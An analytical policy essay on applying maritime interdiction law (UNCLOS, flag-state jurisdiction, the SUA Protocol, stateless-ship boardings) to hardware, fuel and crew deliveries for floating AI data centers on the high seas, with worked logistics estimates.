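# High-seas interdiction as a model for stopping hardware shipments to offshore AI clusters

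## Floating data centers, shipments to them and the rule of the flag state

Interdiction means stopping, searching and if necessary seizing a ship or its cargo before it reaches its destination. Since 2003 governments have created several legal ways to interdict ships they suspect of carrying nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the materials for making them. In the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched that year, participating states agree to use their existing laws more fully to intercept such cargo, according to the Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative*. Under bilateral boarding agreements, which the US State Department outlines in *Ship Boarding Agreements*, the United States or its partner may ask the other to confirm a suspect ship's nationality and authorize a boarding, a search and possibly detention. Members of the *2005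 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005 SUA Protocol) must make it a crime to transport such weapons by sea, and have a procedure for asking each other's permission to board.

No comparable arrangement for computing hardware is known to be in force. The case for one starts from proposals to limit how many accelerators (the chips used to train and run AI models) anyone may link together without permission. If states adopted such limits, an operator might put the chips on a ship or barge far from any coast to avoid them. A floating data center would have to bring in its accelerators, power equipment and crew, so states that wanted to stop it might try to block the deliveries.

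### The Del Complex proposal

The idea reached a wide public at the end of October 2023. President Biden had just signed an executive order requiring firms that train powerful AI models to report to the US government. The same week, an outfit named Del Complex announced the "BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster", a solar-powered barge in international waters carrying 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean*, the barge would have a permanent population and a private security force, and Del Complex meant each cluster to become a nation state. The announcement drew more than 2.2 million views, and many people who replied believed it.

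The Del Complex barge was almost certainly an art project. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* found that Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation", sold clothing and digital collectibles, and had a website with the garbled text and odd faces typical of AI-generated pictures. The article traced it to Sterling Crispin, whom the arts organization RedLine describes in *Sterling Crispin* as a conceptual artist and software engineer. Crispin would answer questions only in character, as a Del Complex researcher. After the article appeared, Crispin objected that Del Complex was "a legally recognized corporation" and denied dealing in satire, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Solar-powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations*. An artist can register a company, so legal recognition wouldn't rule out an art project. Nobody produced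 a barge, and the most solid thing anyone found was a hiring campaign on LinkedIn, for which Crispin showed Vice screenshots of 30 applicants.

The barge's solar panels also could not have powered its chips. Data Center Dynamics put the price of the chips at about $300 million and their power demand at around 100 megawatts. The power figure looks too high for 10,000 chips, because an H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, which comes to about 13 megawatts before cooling. Even that is several times what a deck full of panels could deliver. Del Complex later added gas turbines to the design, which would need fuel deliveries.

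More serious engineers have since taken up parts of the idea. The American startup Panthalassa has a full-scale prototype of a self-propelled, wave-powered computing node for use hundreds of miles from any coast, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026). The offshore engineering group Seatrium has designed a 30-megawatt barge without engines that would be moored at a jetty, according to Bureau Veritas' *Seatrium's Floating Data Center* (2026).

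### Distance from the coast

The Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) divides the sea into zones by distance from land. "International waters", the phrase in most of the coverage, is not one of them. The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometers) from the coast, and the coastal state is sovereign there. The exclusive economic zone extends from the edge of the territorial sea up to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometers) from the coast. The coastal state is not sovereign in this zone, but it controls fishing, mining and other economic uses, including energy production from water, currents and winds. Under Article 60, it also has the exclusive right to authorize artificial islands and installations with an economic purpose, and to regulate their operation. Everything farther out is high seas, and no state may claim sovereignty over any part of them. The United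 States has not ratified the Convention but accepts it as a statement of customary law.

For a floating data center, the 200-mile line therefore matters far more than the 12-mile line. An installation 60 miles out would need the coastal state's permission, and one powered by waves would need permission both for the structure and for producing energy. Thailand acted against a smaller structure in April 2019, when its navy seized and dismantled a private "seastead", a small floating home off the Thai coast whose occupants hoped to found an independent community. The government saw the plan as a threat to Thai sovereignty, according to Simpson in the journal *Transformations*.

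Beyond 200 miles, Article 87 of the Convention gives states freedom of navigation and the freedom to construct artificial islands and other installations that international law permits. States must use these freedoms with "due regard" for the interests of other states, but this duty is vague and gives no navy the power to board. An operator who places accelerators on the high seas, or ships more of them there, breaks no general rule of the law of the sea. A state that wants to interfere needs a specific rule that allows it.

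### The flag state's authority

The freedom of the high seas belongs to states, and a ship enjoys it through the state whose flag it flies. Article 91 lets each state decide which ships to register. It requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but the Convention does not define the term. Under Article 92, a ship may sail under only one flag and is subject to that state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas, except in exceptional cases expressly provided for in the Convention or another treaty. The Convention's own exceptions include piracy and lack of nationality. Outside these exceptions, a Danish frigate that meets a Liberian freighter may follow it, photograph it and radio the Liberian authorities, but the frigate's crew may not board it without Liberia's permission.

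This holds even when the inspectors act for the whole international community. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2024) looked at how the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining, could inspect mining ships. Pew's first example of a likely problem is a flag state lawfully refusing to let the Authority's inspectors board. Inspectors of computing hardware would meet the same obstacle unless flag states had agreed to inspections beforehand.

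Most of the flag state's protection also applies in other countries' exclusive economic zones, because Article 58 extends the high-seas rules to those zones wherever they do not conflict with the coastal state's special rights. The Helsinki District Court, for example, ruled that it had no jurisdiction over an incident on a Cook Islands-flagged ship in Finland's zone. Prosecutors appealed, but two senior shipping lawyers told Lloyd's List that the court could not feasibly have decided otherwise. The shipping press was uneasy about the ruling because it also protects people who mean harm.

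Shipowners determine which states hold this authority by choosing where to register their ships, and they need not choose their own country. Many prefer open registries, which accept foreign owners and which critics call flags of convenience. The Arms Control Association has noted that these usually attract owners with lighter rules and lower fees. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), the three largest registries at the start of 2026 were Liberia, with 447 million deadweight tons of carrying capacity, Panama with 350 million and the Marshall Islands with 318 million. Together they had about 45% of the world total of 2.5 billion. The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. The ten largest open registries have over 55% of the global merchant fleet, according to the shipping institute ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

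Jennifer Parker of the Lowy Institute, writing about the US boardings of tankers linked to Venezuela, reports from experience that states with open registries commonly let another navy board ships under their flag, because they have no real connection with those ships. Panama, for example, authorized the US interception of the tanker *Centuries* on December 20, 2025. A handful of cooperative registries could therefore open a large part of the world fleet to inspection. However, this evidence concerns oil tankers and a request from Washington. A registry that earned good money from floating data centers and their suppliers would have a reason to refuse that Panama did not have over one tanker.

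### Boarding, search and seizure

In law, an interdiction can involve three separate acts, and permission for one does not include permission for the next.

The most limited form of interdiction is boarding a ship to check its papers. Under Article 110 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship with reasonable grounds to suspect, for instance, that a ship has no nationality may send a boat under an officer to verify the ship's right to fly its flag. If suspicion remains after the documents are checked, the officers may examine the ship further, "with all possible consideration". If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship must be compensated for any loss.

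Searching cargo is a larger intrusion, and the 2005 SUA Protocol tightly restricts it. A state that wants to search another member's ship for weapons materials must ask that member to confirm the ship's nationality and then to authorize boarding, searching and questioning. The flag state may agree, send its own officers, join the operation or decline. If the searchers find evidence of an offence, they need further authorization to detain the ship, its cargo and the people on board.

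Under the protocol, the flag state keeps the right to seize cargo permanently and to arrest and prosecute people after any boarding, though it may consent to another state doing so if that state has jurisdiction over the offence. Some governments apply this rule strictly. When Denmark joined in 2018, it declared that its permission to board means only that Denmark will not complain of an infringement of its sovereignty, and that Danish authorities cannot authorize another state to take legal action on Denmark's behalf. The declaration appears in the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*.

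In a hypothetical case, a French warship stops a Panamanian-flagged freighter carrying 500 racks of accelerators to a barge on the high seas, on suspicion that its Panamanian registration is false. The papers turn out to be in order, so the French no longer have grounds for the visit and need Panama's consent to open the containers. Even if Panama consents and the racks are there, France cannot confiscate them or charge the captain unless some law makes carrying them an offence and gives a court jurisdiction over the ship. The SUA Protocol provides such an offence for nuclear warheads, but no treaty does so for accelerators as such.

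### The supply ship and the data center

The freighter and the barge are also legally separate, and they may well have different flags. If the freighter is registered in Panama and the barge in Liberia, Panama's permission to search the freighter does not give anyone the right to board the barge.

The freighter is plainly a ship, but the barge may not be. In *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises*, a legal analysis that assumed Del Complex's claims were true, McDonough Monroy (2023) argued that the answer could depend on propulsion. A cluster that can navigate is arguably a ship and falls under its flag state, while one that cannot is closer to an artificial island and falls under the state that builds or deploys it. Panthalassa's nodes would be ships by that test, and Seatrium's barge would be an installation. The test is open to doubt, because the Convention does not define a ship and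 many states register barges without engines. The SUA Protocol uses a broader definition for its own purposes, under which any floating craft not permanently attached to the seabed is a ship.

The classification matters most if no state is responsible for the data center. Article 110 allows a warship to board a ship without nationality, and McDonough Monroy argues that every state could then also enforce its own laws on board. But McDonough Monroy points out that the Convention has no equivalent provision for an artificial island without a state. Warships would therefore have no equivalent right under the Convention to board a barge with no flag and no engines.

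Declaring the barge a country would not help its owners. Del Complex invoked the traditional criteria of statehood: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. McDonough Monroy cites Sealand as a counterexample. Its occupiers proclaimed the disused British platform in the North Sea a state, but no government has ever recognized it. An operator who flew an invented flag instead of a real country's would risk making the cluster stateless, and so easier to board. The better strategy for the operator, which McDonough Monroy also mentions, is to register in a sympathetic country. This is the hard case for interdiction, since the barge then has a lawful flag and a government willing to refuse requests to board it.

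### What "unlicensed" could mean

An unlicensed cluster is a group of linked accelerators operating without an authorization that a law or agreement would require. As of December 2026, no international license for computing capacity exists. Even the executive order that Del Complex mocked required only reporting, not permission, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Whether a cluster at sea is unlicensed therefore depends on whose rule it breaks, which also determines who may act.

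If the barge lies inside an exclusive economic zone and counts as an installation, it needs the coastal state's authorization under Article 60. This requirement is already law, but it covers the structure and its use and has no threshold for computing power. If the flag state required a license for large clusters, it could enforce the requirement on its own ships anywhere on the high seas, or invite another navy to help. Operators would avoid registering their barges in such a state.

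The operator's home country can also claim jurisdiction, because a state may assert it over its own citizens and companies even for what they do abroad (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, 2026). Richardson and colleagues estimate that US companies operate 48% of data center projects outside the United States, measured by investment, so US jurisdiction already extends to a great deal of hardware abroad. A US company that ran a cluster at sea without a license required by US law could face fines at home, without anyone having to board the cluster. But Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends on enforcement power and the company's cooperation, not just on a legal claim. At sea, the flag state might also contest the claim. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that in 2020 the arbitrators in the *Enrica Lexie* case between Italy and India took a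 broad view of the flag state's exclusive authority, extending it to making rules for a ship as well as enforcing them. On that view, a flag state could dispute another country's right to license what happens on board.

The remaining possibility is a treaty, which might require a license for any cluster above a certain number of H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Article 109 of the Convention is a precedent for outlawing an unauthorized activity at sea. It covers radio and television broadcasts to the public from the high seas in breach of international regulations. The states that may prosecute include the flag state, the broadcaster's home state and any state where people can receive the signal. A computing treaty could contain a similar list, but it would bind only the states that joined. If a cluster flew the flag of a state that stayed out, the members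 would consider it unlicensed, but it would be legal under the flag state's law, and they would need that state's permission to board it.

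## What a floating data center needs delivered, and when

Interdiction can stop only what still has to cross the sea. A floating data center needs accelerators, generators, fuel, spare parts and people, but an operator can put much of this aboard before the structure leaves port. How much has to be delivered later depends on the design.

### Projects in late 2026

No large floating data center operates anywhere yet, and most of the planned ones would stay close to land. The South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries and the Dallas developer Mousterian signed an engineering contract on July 22, 2026 for floating units with 50 megawatts of IT capacity each, according to Pipeline's *M3, Samsung to Partner on First US Floating Data Center* (2026). Samsung expects an order for two units, which it would build in Korea, moor on an inland river in Texas and connect to the local grid, according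 to Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026). It prefers a river to the coast because of hurricanes. The order depends on Mousterian finding a tenant, and the developer was still looking at the start of December, according to Giella's *Texas may get world's largest floating data center* (2026). The target date is 2028.

Samsung also has a more self-sufficient 50-megawatt concept with its own generators, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Heavy Industries Launches Offshore Data Centers to Target Global Market* (2026). James's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro* (2026) reports that it could run on fuel cells supplied with liquefied natural gas (LNG). The American Bureau of Shipping, which checks ship designs against safety rules, has approved a 200-megawatt version in principle, as gCaptain's *ABS and Samsung Heavy Industries Advance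 50 MW and 200 MW Floating* (2026) reported.

Seatrium's 30-megawatt barge would also generate its own power, but it would sit at a jetty. It consists of six 5-megawatt modules, each with its own servers, cooling and power distribution, according to the trade magazine Offshore. The startup Atomarine plans barges of 75 to 100 megawatts for coastal waters, with a separate gas-burning power vessel moored alongside. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* also advertises standalone systems that could go "anywhere on Earth", but it illustrates them with renderings and gives no date for a first barge.

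Panthalassa's wave-powered nodes, intended for the open ocean, are tiny by comparison. The newest, Ocean 3, is 170 feet (52 meters) long and will generate about 30 kilowatts, enough for 23 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. In early December it had reached its last stop before going to sea, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*. The company plans a 200-kilowatt commercial node for 2027. It has raised more than $300 million and unveiled a factory in Washington state in November, according to OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026). The Scottish developer Mocean Energy wants to group 500-kilowatt wave and solar units into clusters of up to 100 megawatts, but its trial unit produced about 10 kilowatts, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026).

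The worked example below is hypothetical, because none of these developers has announced a 50-megawatt unit for the high seas. The barge is the size of the one Samsung is designing, has its own gas-fired power, and sits 250 nautical miles (463 kilometers) from the nearest coast. Holding it there would be difficult because the ocean at that distance is often several kilometers deep. The operator would need very long mooring lines, or thrusters that burn extra fuel.

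### Fitting out in the shipyard

Accelerators are easiest to install in a shipyard, where there are cranes and shore power and the deck stays level. Suppose the operator chooses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a widely used system that links 72 accelerators in one rack. According to published figures, each rack draws about 132 kilowatts and weighs about 1.36 tonnes. If the racks use all 50 megawatts of IT power, the barge holds about 379 of them (50,000 ÷ 132), with roughly 27,300 accelerators and a total weight of about 515 tonnes.

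Each of these accelerators has about 2.5 times the peak computing speed of an H100, so the barge would be equivalent to around 68,000 H100s. The true number would be somewhat lower, because storage and network equipment also need power. Nvidia's newer racks each draw more power, so 50 megawatts would power fewer of them.

This is a small cargo. If packing adds 20% to the weight, the shipment weighs about 620 tonnes. At ten crated racks to a 40-foot container, it fills 38 containers, while the largest container ships carry about 12,000. A Boeing 777 freighter lifts about 100 tonnes, so six or seven flights could also bring everything to an airport near the yard. Analysts estimate that one rack costs around $3 million, so the cargo is worth more than $1.1 billion and the cost of the flights would hardly matter. The accelerators might therefore first travel by sea when they leave the yard inside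 the barge.

Generators are much harder to move. A power-station gas engine produces about 18 megawatts and weighs more than 300 tonnes. The barge would need at least three, plus a fourth if the operator wanted a spare. They would almost certainly reach the yard by ship or barge, and the yard would install them before departure. Stopping either kind of equipment at this stage falls to export and port controls, which a later section covers.

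### Towing to the site

A barge without engines has to be towed to its site. At an assumed 5 knots, a site 250 nautical miles from the yard is about two days away, and a crossing of 5,000 nautical miles takes six weeks. Throughout the tow, the entire cluster is aboard one slow, conspicuous vessel. A navy would have no better opportunity to stop the accelerators at sea, but it would have to board the data center itself, under whatever flag the barge flies.

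A barge is normally towed into place once, but its owners can tow it elsewhere if their plans change, as The Next Web's *Samsung wants to float AI data centres in Texas* points out. An operator could therefore lawfully install accelerators for a coastal site, run them there for a year, and then tow the barge to the high seas with all of them aboard, so no chips would be shipped after the fitting out.

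The operator could also tow the barge out empty and send the racks afterwards. Workers would then have to lift 379 racks, each weighing over a tonne, onto a moving deck and connect their cooling pipes at sea. The operator would have little reason to attempt this unless every port with a suitable yard refused to let the accelerators aboard.

### Fuel

Projects near land mostly avoid fuel deliveries. Samsung's Texas units would use the grid, and Mousterian's Houston site is next to a gas-fired power plant, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas Startup Mousterian Inks Deal for Its First U.S. Floating Data Center* (2026). On the high seas the operator must bring the fuel to the barge. The amount follows from the energy used in a day:

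Daily fuel = power × 86,400 seconds ÷ (efficiency × heating value)

With 50 megawatts of output, generators that turn 45% of the fuel's energy into electricity, and LNG at 50 megajoules per kilogram, this gives

50 × 86,400 ÷ (0.45 × 50) = 192,000 kilograms, or about 190 tonnes a day.

The 190 tonnes covers only the computing equipment. Atomarine models cooling and other overheads as an extra 10%, which would raise the total to about 210 tonnes. Fuel cells that are 60% efficient would cut the original 190 tonnes to about 145.

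The number of voyages depends mainly on tank size. A cubic meter of LNG weighs about 0.45 tonnes, so a small 7,500-cubic-meter LNG supply ship carries about 3,400 tonnes, enough for 18 days. A standard ocean-going LNG carrier holds 174,000 cubic meters, or about 78,000 tonnes. The table compares these options with diesel and wave power, all for 50 megawatts of electricity.

| Power source | Fuel per day | Fuel voyages |
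|---|---|---|
| LNG from a 7,500 m³ supply ship | 190 tonnes | 1.7 a month |
| LNG from a 174,000 m³ carrier that stays as the storage tank | 190 tonnes | One every 13 months |
| Diesel from a 50,000-tonne tanker that stays as the storage tank | 220 tonnes | One every 7 months |
| 125 wave-powered nodes of 400 kilowatts | None | None |

The large carrier is a realistic option. Atomarine shows an LNG carrier as the type of ship its first power vessels are based on. Around 0.1% of a full cargo, or about 80 tonnes, evaporates every day, but the generators would burn it anyway. Large storage also reduces the number of transfers at sea. Crews normally pump LNG from ship to ship in sheltered water or moderate waves, and on the open ocean they might wait days for suitable weather.

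Larger clusters lose much of this advantage. Atomarine envisions a campus of six barges totaling 450 megawatts. The campus would burn more than 1,700 tonnes of fuel a day and empty the same carrier in about 45 days.

Delivering fuel by air is not feasible. A helicopter that lifts 1.5 tonnes would have to make more than 120 flights a day, and a barge has no runway for larger aircraft. A nuclear reactor would remove the need for frequent fuel deliveries, since it can run for years on one load. Atomarine expects to replace its gas vessels with nuclear ones eventually, and Samsung is considering small reactors for the long term, but neither company has a reactor ready to install.

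### Parts and crew

Accelerators fail often in large clusters. *Floating Data Centers*, a commentary by American Bureau of Shipping executive Genco, cites Meta's experience training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Something failed about every three hours, and the chips or their memory caused roughly half of the failures. At the same rate, a barge with 27,300 accelerators would have about 200 chip or memory failures a month.

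Many faults disappear after a restart, so 200 replacements a month is an upper estimate. A rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and holds 18 removable trays of four accelerators each, so a tray can't weigh more than about 75 kilograms. Even if every failure required a new tray, a month's supply would weigh at most 15 tonnes and fit in one container. The operator could load a year's supply before departure and need no replacements delivered at sea during that time.

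The power plant would also need filters, lubricating oil and engine components, delivered regularly with the other stores. Genco notes that a training run's power draw can rise or fall by 30% to 60% within milliseconds. On land the grid absorbs some of these swings, but an isolated barge would need batteries or spare generating capacity.

Staffing is harder to estimate, because nobody has run such a barge. Suppose 60 people work aboard and each stays four weeks. If each eats 3 kilograms of food a day, they need about 5 tonnes a month. Equipment on board can make fresh water from seawater. One supply ship a month could bring the food, the parts and the replacement crew. Including LNG deliveries by the small supply ship, the barge would need two or three ship visits a month.

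Helicopters could handle crew changes at this distance. A large offshore model such as the Sikorsky S-92 carries up to 19 passengers and has a range of around 500 nautical miles, so four flights could exchange all 60 people, probably refueling on the barge. Farther out, helicopters become impractical and crews would have to come by ship. The rules for boarding foreign ships do not apply to aircraft in flight, so a navy that stopped every supply ship might still not prevent crew changes by helicopter.

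### Replacing and adding accelerators

A barge can outlast several generations of accelerators. Atomarine says its platforms last 20 to 40 years, while Nvidia now introduces new accelerators about once a year and large owners depreciate theirs over five or six years. An operator who replaced everything every five years would need another 38 containers each time, which one large offshore supply vessel could bring in a couple of trips.

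The operator could avoid even those trips by towing the barge back to port. A modular design would let workers replace part of the cluster at a time. One of Seatrium's 5-megawatt modules can power 38 racks of the type in this example. But a visit to port exposes the barge to the port country's inspectors, so an operator without a license might prefer to replace the racks at sea. Replacement at sea is the clearest case in which a shipment of accelerators would cross the high seas to a working cluster.

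To expand, the operator would probably bring in another barge. Atomarine plans to grow its campus by towing out one complete platform after another, so each new platform would have to be fitted out and towed. The operator could add racks to the original barge only if it had spare power and cooling.

Helicopters could deliver small quantities of chips. A complete rack is too tall for the cabin of an ordinary offshore helicopter, but its trays would fit. A helicopter that carries 1.5 tonnes can bring at least 20 trays with 80 accelerators, or about 200 H100-equivalents. Five flights would add 1,000 H100-equivalents, provided that the barge had empty racks waiting. Replacing all 27,300 accelerators this way would take about 340 flights, or almost a year at one a day. The flights would be expensive, but their cost would be small compared with the price of the chips.

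### The same capacity from waves

Panthalassa's design changes nearly every step of this supply chain. Garth Sheldon-Coulson, its chief executive, explained the plan in Latitude Media's *Building inference data centers on the high seas*. A tug would tow each node about 50 miles offshore and turn it upright. The shape of the hull would then push it forward as the waves lift it. The chips sit in a sealed, nitrogen-filled compartment cooled by the sea, and they send their results to land by satellite. If the chips fail or become outdated, the uncrewed node returns to port on command. The trip takes a week or two, and workers in port replace the whole compartment.

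Sheldon-Coulson expects the best node size for most uses to be around 400 kilowatts. At that size, 50 megawatts would take 125 nodes, each with enough power for three of the racks in the example. It would take 250 of the 200-kilowatt nodes planned for 2027, or almost 1,700 Ocean 3 nodes.

Nodes would work for three to five years between exchanges, according to TBPN Digest's *Panthalassa is building ocean-based energy platforms to power distributed AI compute* (2025), a summary of an earlier interview with Sheldon-Coulson. If the interval were four years, about 31 of the 125 nodes would return each year, or two to three a month. The gas-powered barge needs about as many voyages for its fuel and stores, but the nodes make theirs without a supply ship. Nothing would be delivered by air, because nobody is on board to receive or install it.

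The interval is still only a plan. Panthalassa's prototypes have operated at sea for weeks, but its regular production nodes have not yet gone to sea. If salt water or storms disabled the nodes after six months, the same fleet would make about 20 return trips a month, and nodes that could no longer steer would need a tug.

The fleet would also be less useful than a barge for some work. Sheldon-Coulson said it would suit long-running tasks and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated practice, but not traditional training on 100 megawatts of tightly connected chips. Radio links could join nearby nodes, though he does not expect most uses to need them. An operator who wanted one large training cluster would still need something like the barge, which requires fuel and a crew. Whoever writes the licensing rule would have to decide whether 125 separate nodes count as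 a single cluster.

### How long a cluster could run without deliveries

Under a boarding agreement that covered only accelerators, navies might find nothing to seize for years. Once a barge leaves the yard with its racks installed, it might not need another shipment of chips for five years, and the operator could bring it to a friendly port to load them. The barge needs fuel, parts and new crews much more often, so a navy trying to shut down a barge already in place would have to stop those deliveries.

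If the gas-powered barge had small tanks, fuel would be the first supply to run out. It would lose power within 18 days with 7,500 cubic meters of storage, but could run for 13 months with a full LNG carrier alongside, and longer if the operator switched off some racks. Cutting off spare parts would give a navy even less leverage. At Meta's failure rate, a barge without spares would lose about 9% of its accelerators in a year if each fault disabled one chip, or around 30% if each disabled a whole tray of four. The crew could stay well past four weeks if the food lasted, since merchant sailors often serve for many months at a time.

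A ban on fuel would also be hard to enforce. Hundreds of ships carry LNG, and a tanker on its way to the barge looks like any other until it changes course. Accelerators in a container would be an unusual find, but LNG on an LNG carrier would not, so a boarding party would have to show from the ship's contracts, route or messages where the cargo was going.

A fleet of wave-powered nodes would have no supply ships for a navy to stop. The navy could intercept the nodes, each with about 220 accelerators, or governments could wait for them in the ports where they go for new chips. Panthalassa intends to put later factories near the strongest waves, mostly in the Southern Hemisphere, so the cooperation of a few coastal states there might matter more than patrols at sea.

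## When a warship may board a foreign ship without permission

A navy that wanted to stop deliveries to a floating data center would first look for a power it already has. Article 110, one of the Convention's *General Provisions* on the high seas, gives warships a right of visit, which lets them board a foreign merchant ship without anyone's permission. The warship needs "reasonable ground for suspecting" at least one of five things:

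- The ship is engaged in piracy.
- The ship is engaged in the slave trade.
- The ship is making unauthorized broadcasts, and the warship's state has jurisdiction over them.
- The ship has no nationality.
- The ship has the same nationality as the warship, although it flies a foreign flag or refuses to show one.

The slave trade is the only ground on this list that concerns what a ship is carrying. Article 110 gives a warship no more right to board a freighter full of nuclear warheads or AI accelerators than one full of wheat. When Spanish forces stopped the *So San* in 2002 with North Korean missiles aboard, they relied on doubts about its nationality.

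The other grounds are too narrow to help. Piracy means violence, detention or plunder for private ends by the people on a private ship, usually against another ship. The broadcasting ground covers only radio and television programs for the general public. The last ground depends on where a ship is registered, not who owns it, so a US warship could not use it to board an American company's barge properly registered in Liberia.

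Article 110 also exempts government ships on non-commercial service, so a state that ran its own cluster at sea for its own purposes could refuse any boarding. But the article allows boarding under "powers conferred by treaty", so states can agree on further grounds among themselves. Until they do so for computing hardware, the only ground likely to apply is that a ship has no nationality.

### From suspicion to examination

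The Convention does not define "reasonable ground". The term requires less than proof, but the suspicion must concern the ship's nationality, not its cargo.

There was good evidence, for example, that the tanker *Jin Hui*, which Sweden detained in May 2026, was stateless. Panama had removed the ship from its register after the European Union sanctioned it. The ship then broadcast a Syrian flag, but Syria told the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, that it had never registered the ship. Agarwal (2026) recounts the case in *"Statelessness" and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law* and asks whether sanctions alone could justify suspicion. The Convention does not settle this question, but a sanctions listing is weak evidence by itself because it concerns a ship's trade, not its registration.

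A boarding on December 1, 2026 closely followed the steps in Article 110. A Spanish frigate on an EU mission had information from maritime authorities and industry sources that the tanker *Soufia 1* had no valid flag. The frigate intercepted the tanker about 70 nautical miles off Oman, where the right of visit applies as it does on the high seas. Special forces roped down from a helicopter while two boats approached, according to ABC News' *EU naval force boards vessel in the Indian Ocean* (2026). The crew of 24 did not resist. The team photographed the registration papers, and after further consultations the mission confirmed that the ship was flagless.

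The further examination that Article 110 allows when doubts remain is also a way of verifying the flag. Opening sealed containers probably wouldn't help with that.

The Convention also has no provision for what happens if the master refuses. France has treated refusal as a crime. In March 2026 a French court convicted in absentia the captain of the *Boracay*, a tanker that claimed a Benin flag, of failing to comply with orders. Agarwal argues that this reverses the burden of proof, because the master must now prove the ship's nationality once a warship's crew suspects it has none.

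A navy that boards a ship on a mistaken suspicion owes compensation, though probably not if the ship broadcast a false flag. If a mistaken boarding shut down all 27,300 accelerators on the barge in the earlier example, it would cost nearly $2 million a day, assuming each accelerator rents for $3 an hour.

### How a ship comes to have no nationality

The clearest case for boarding without permission is a ship that no state has registered, or that its flag state has removed from its register. Royal Marines boarded the tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel on June 14, 2026, after Cameroon had removed it from its register. MIR Online's *Why Russia's Shadow Fleet Is Harder To Stop Than It Looks* attributes the boarding's legality to that removal, not to British sanctions.

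False registration is more common. The owner claims the flag of a state that never granted it or has withdrawn it, sometimes with forged certificates. The International Maritime Organization has identified 587 ships flying false flags, and nearly 40 states have reported misuse of their flags, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026).

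Under Article 92, a ship that sails under two or more flags, "using them according to convenience", cannot claim any of them, and other states may also treat it as stateless. Lawyers disagree about which ships this covers. McLaughlin, in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, asks whether two states have the ship on their registers at the same time. Agarwal would also include a ship with one valid registration that broadcasts another country's flag on its tracking transponder. That reading would let warships board many more ships, but Agarwal cites no court ruling for it.

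The hardest case is a ship that changes its flag during a voyage. Article 92 forbids this "save in the case of a real transfer of ownership or change of registry". The exception greatly weakens the rule, because a new registration is a change of registry. Painting a new flag on the hull has no legal effect, but a ship may well change nationality if its owner completes the registration paperwork online while it is at sea.

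Navies cannot disregard a valid registration by calling it a sham. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in the *Saiga* and *Virginia G* cases that other states may not refuse to recognize a flag because the required "genuine link" between the ship and its flag state is weak. A 1986 treaty with stricter conditions for registration never entered into force. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes that states might disregard a flag state's exclusive jurisdiction when it is unwilling to control its ships. Deligiannis Virvos, De Lucia and Solski reply in *Interceptions in the high seas* that a ship keeps its nationality even when its flag state supervises it poorly, and that Article 110 therefore gives no right to visit it.

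### What a navy may do with a stateless ship

Article 110 does not specify what the officers may do after they confirm that a ship is stateless. Two theories address this question, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls them the "Any State Theory" and the "Nexus State Theory".

On one view, any state may apply its own law to a stateless ship, including laws on seizure and prosecution. The US Navy's legal handbook takes this view, on the grounds that such ships have no country's protection and so all countries have jurisdiction over them. The main argument for it is practical, since owners could otherwise escape all law by sailing without a flag. Seizing a stateless ship also infringes no flag state's rights.

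The second theory requires a link between the ship and the state that boards it, such as the nationality of the crew or of the real owner. The Convention's text supports this theory, because it expressly lets states seize pirate ships and illegal broadcasting equipment but has no such provision for stateless ships. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues list several leading scholars who require a link. One of them, Papastavridis, accepts that a navy may escort the ship to port, but only to establish the status of the ship and the people aboard.

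Under either theory, a court can order a ship forfeited only if statutes in the court's own country allow it, which is why Britain and the Netherlands were considering new legislation in 2026.

### The *Skipper*

The United States acted on the first theory on December 10, 2025, when the Coast Guard boarded the tanker *Skipper* by helicopter after it left Venezuela with about 1.8 million barrels of crude oil. Guyana denied the ship's claim to Guyanese nationality. On November 26, a magistrate judge in Washington had signed a warrant to seize the ship, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia's *U.S. Unseals Warrant for Tanker Seized by Coast Guard*. The ship had been under US sanctions since 2022, when it was called *Adisa*.

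US forces took the ship to Texas. As of February, it had been at anchor near Galveston since December 21, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Forfeiture for Tanker and Oil Cargo Seized off Venezuela* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice has asked a court to order the forfeiture of the ship and the oil, describing the ship's false flag as "rendering it stateless".

Few lawyers object to the boarding itself. Just Security's *Was the Visit and Seizure of the Skipper* considered it likely lawful but called the legality of the seizure unsettled. TRT World Research Centre's *Stretching the Law of the Sea* was more critical, arguing that Washington had used a limited power of inspection as a basis for US criminal jurisdiction. The date of the warrant gives this criticism some weight, because US officials had decided to take the ship before a boarding party had checked its papers.

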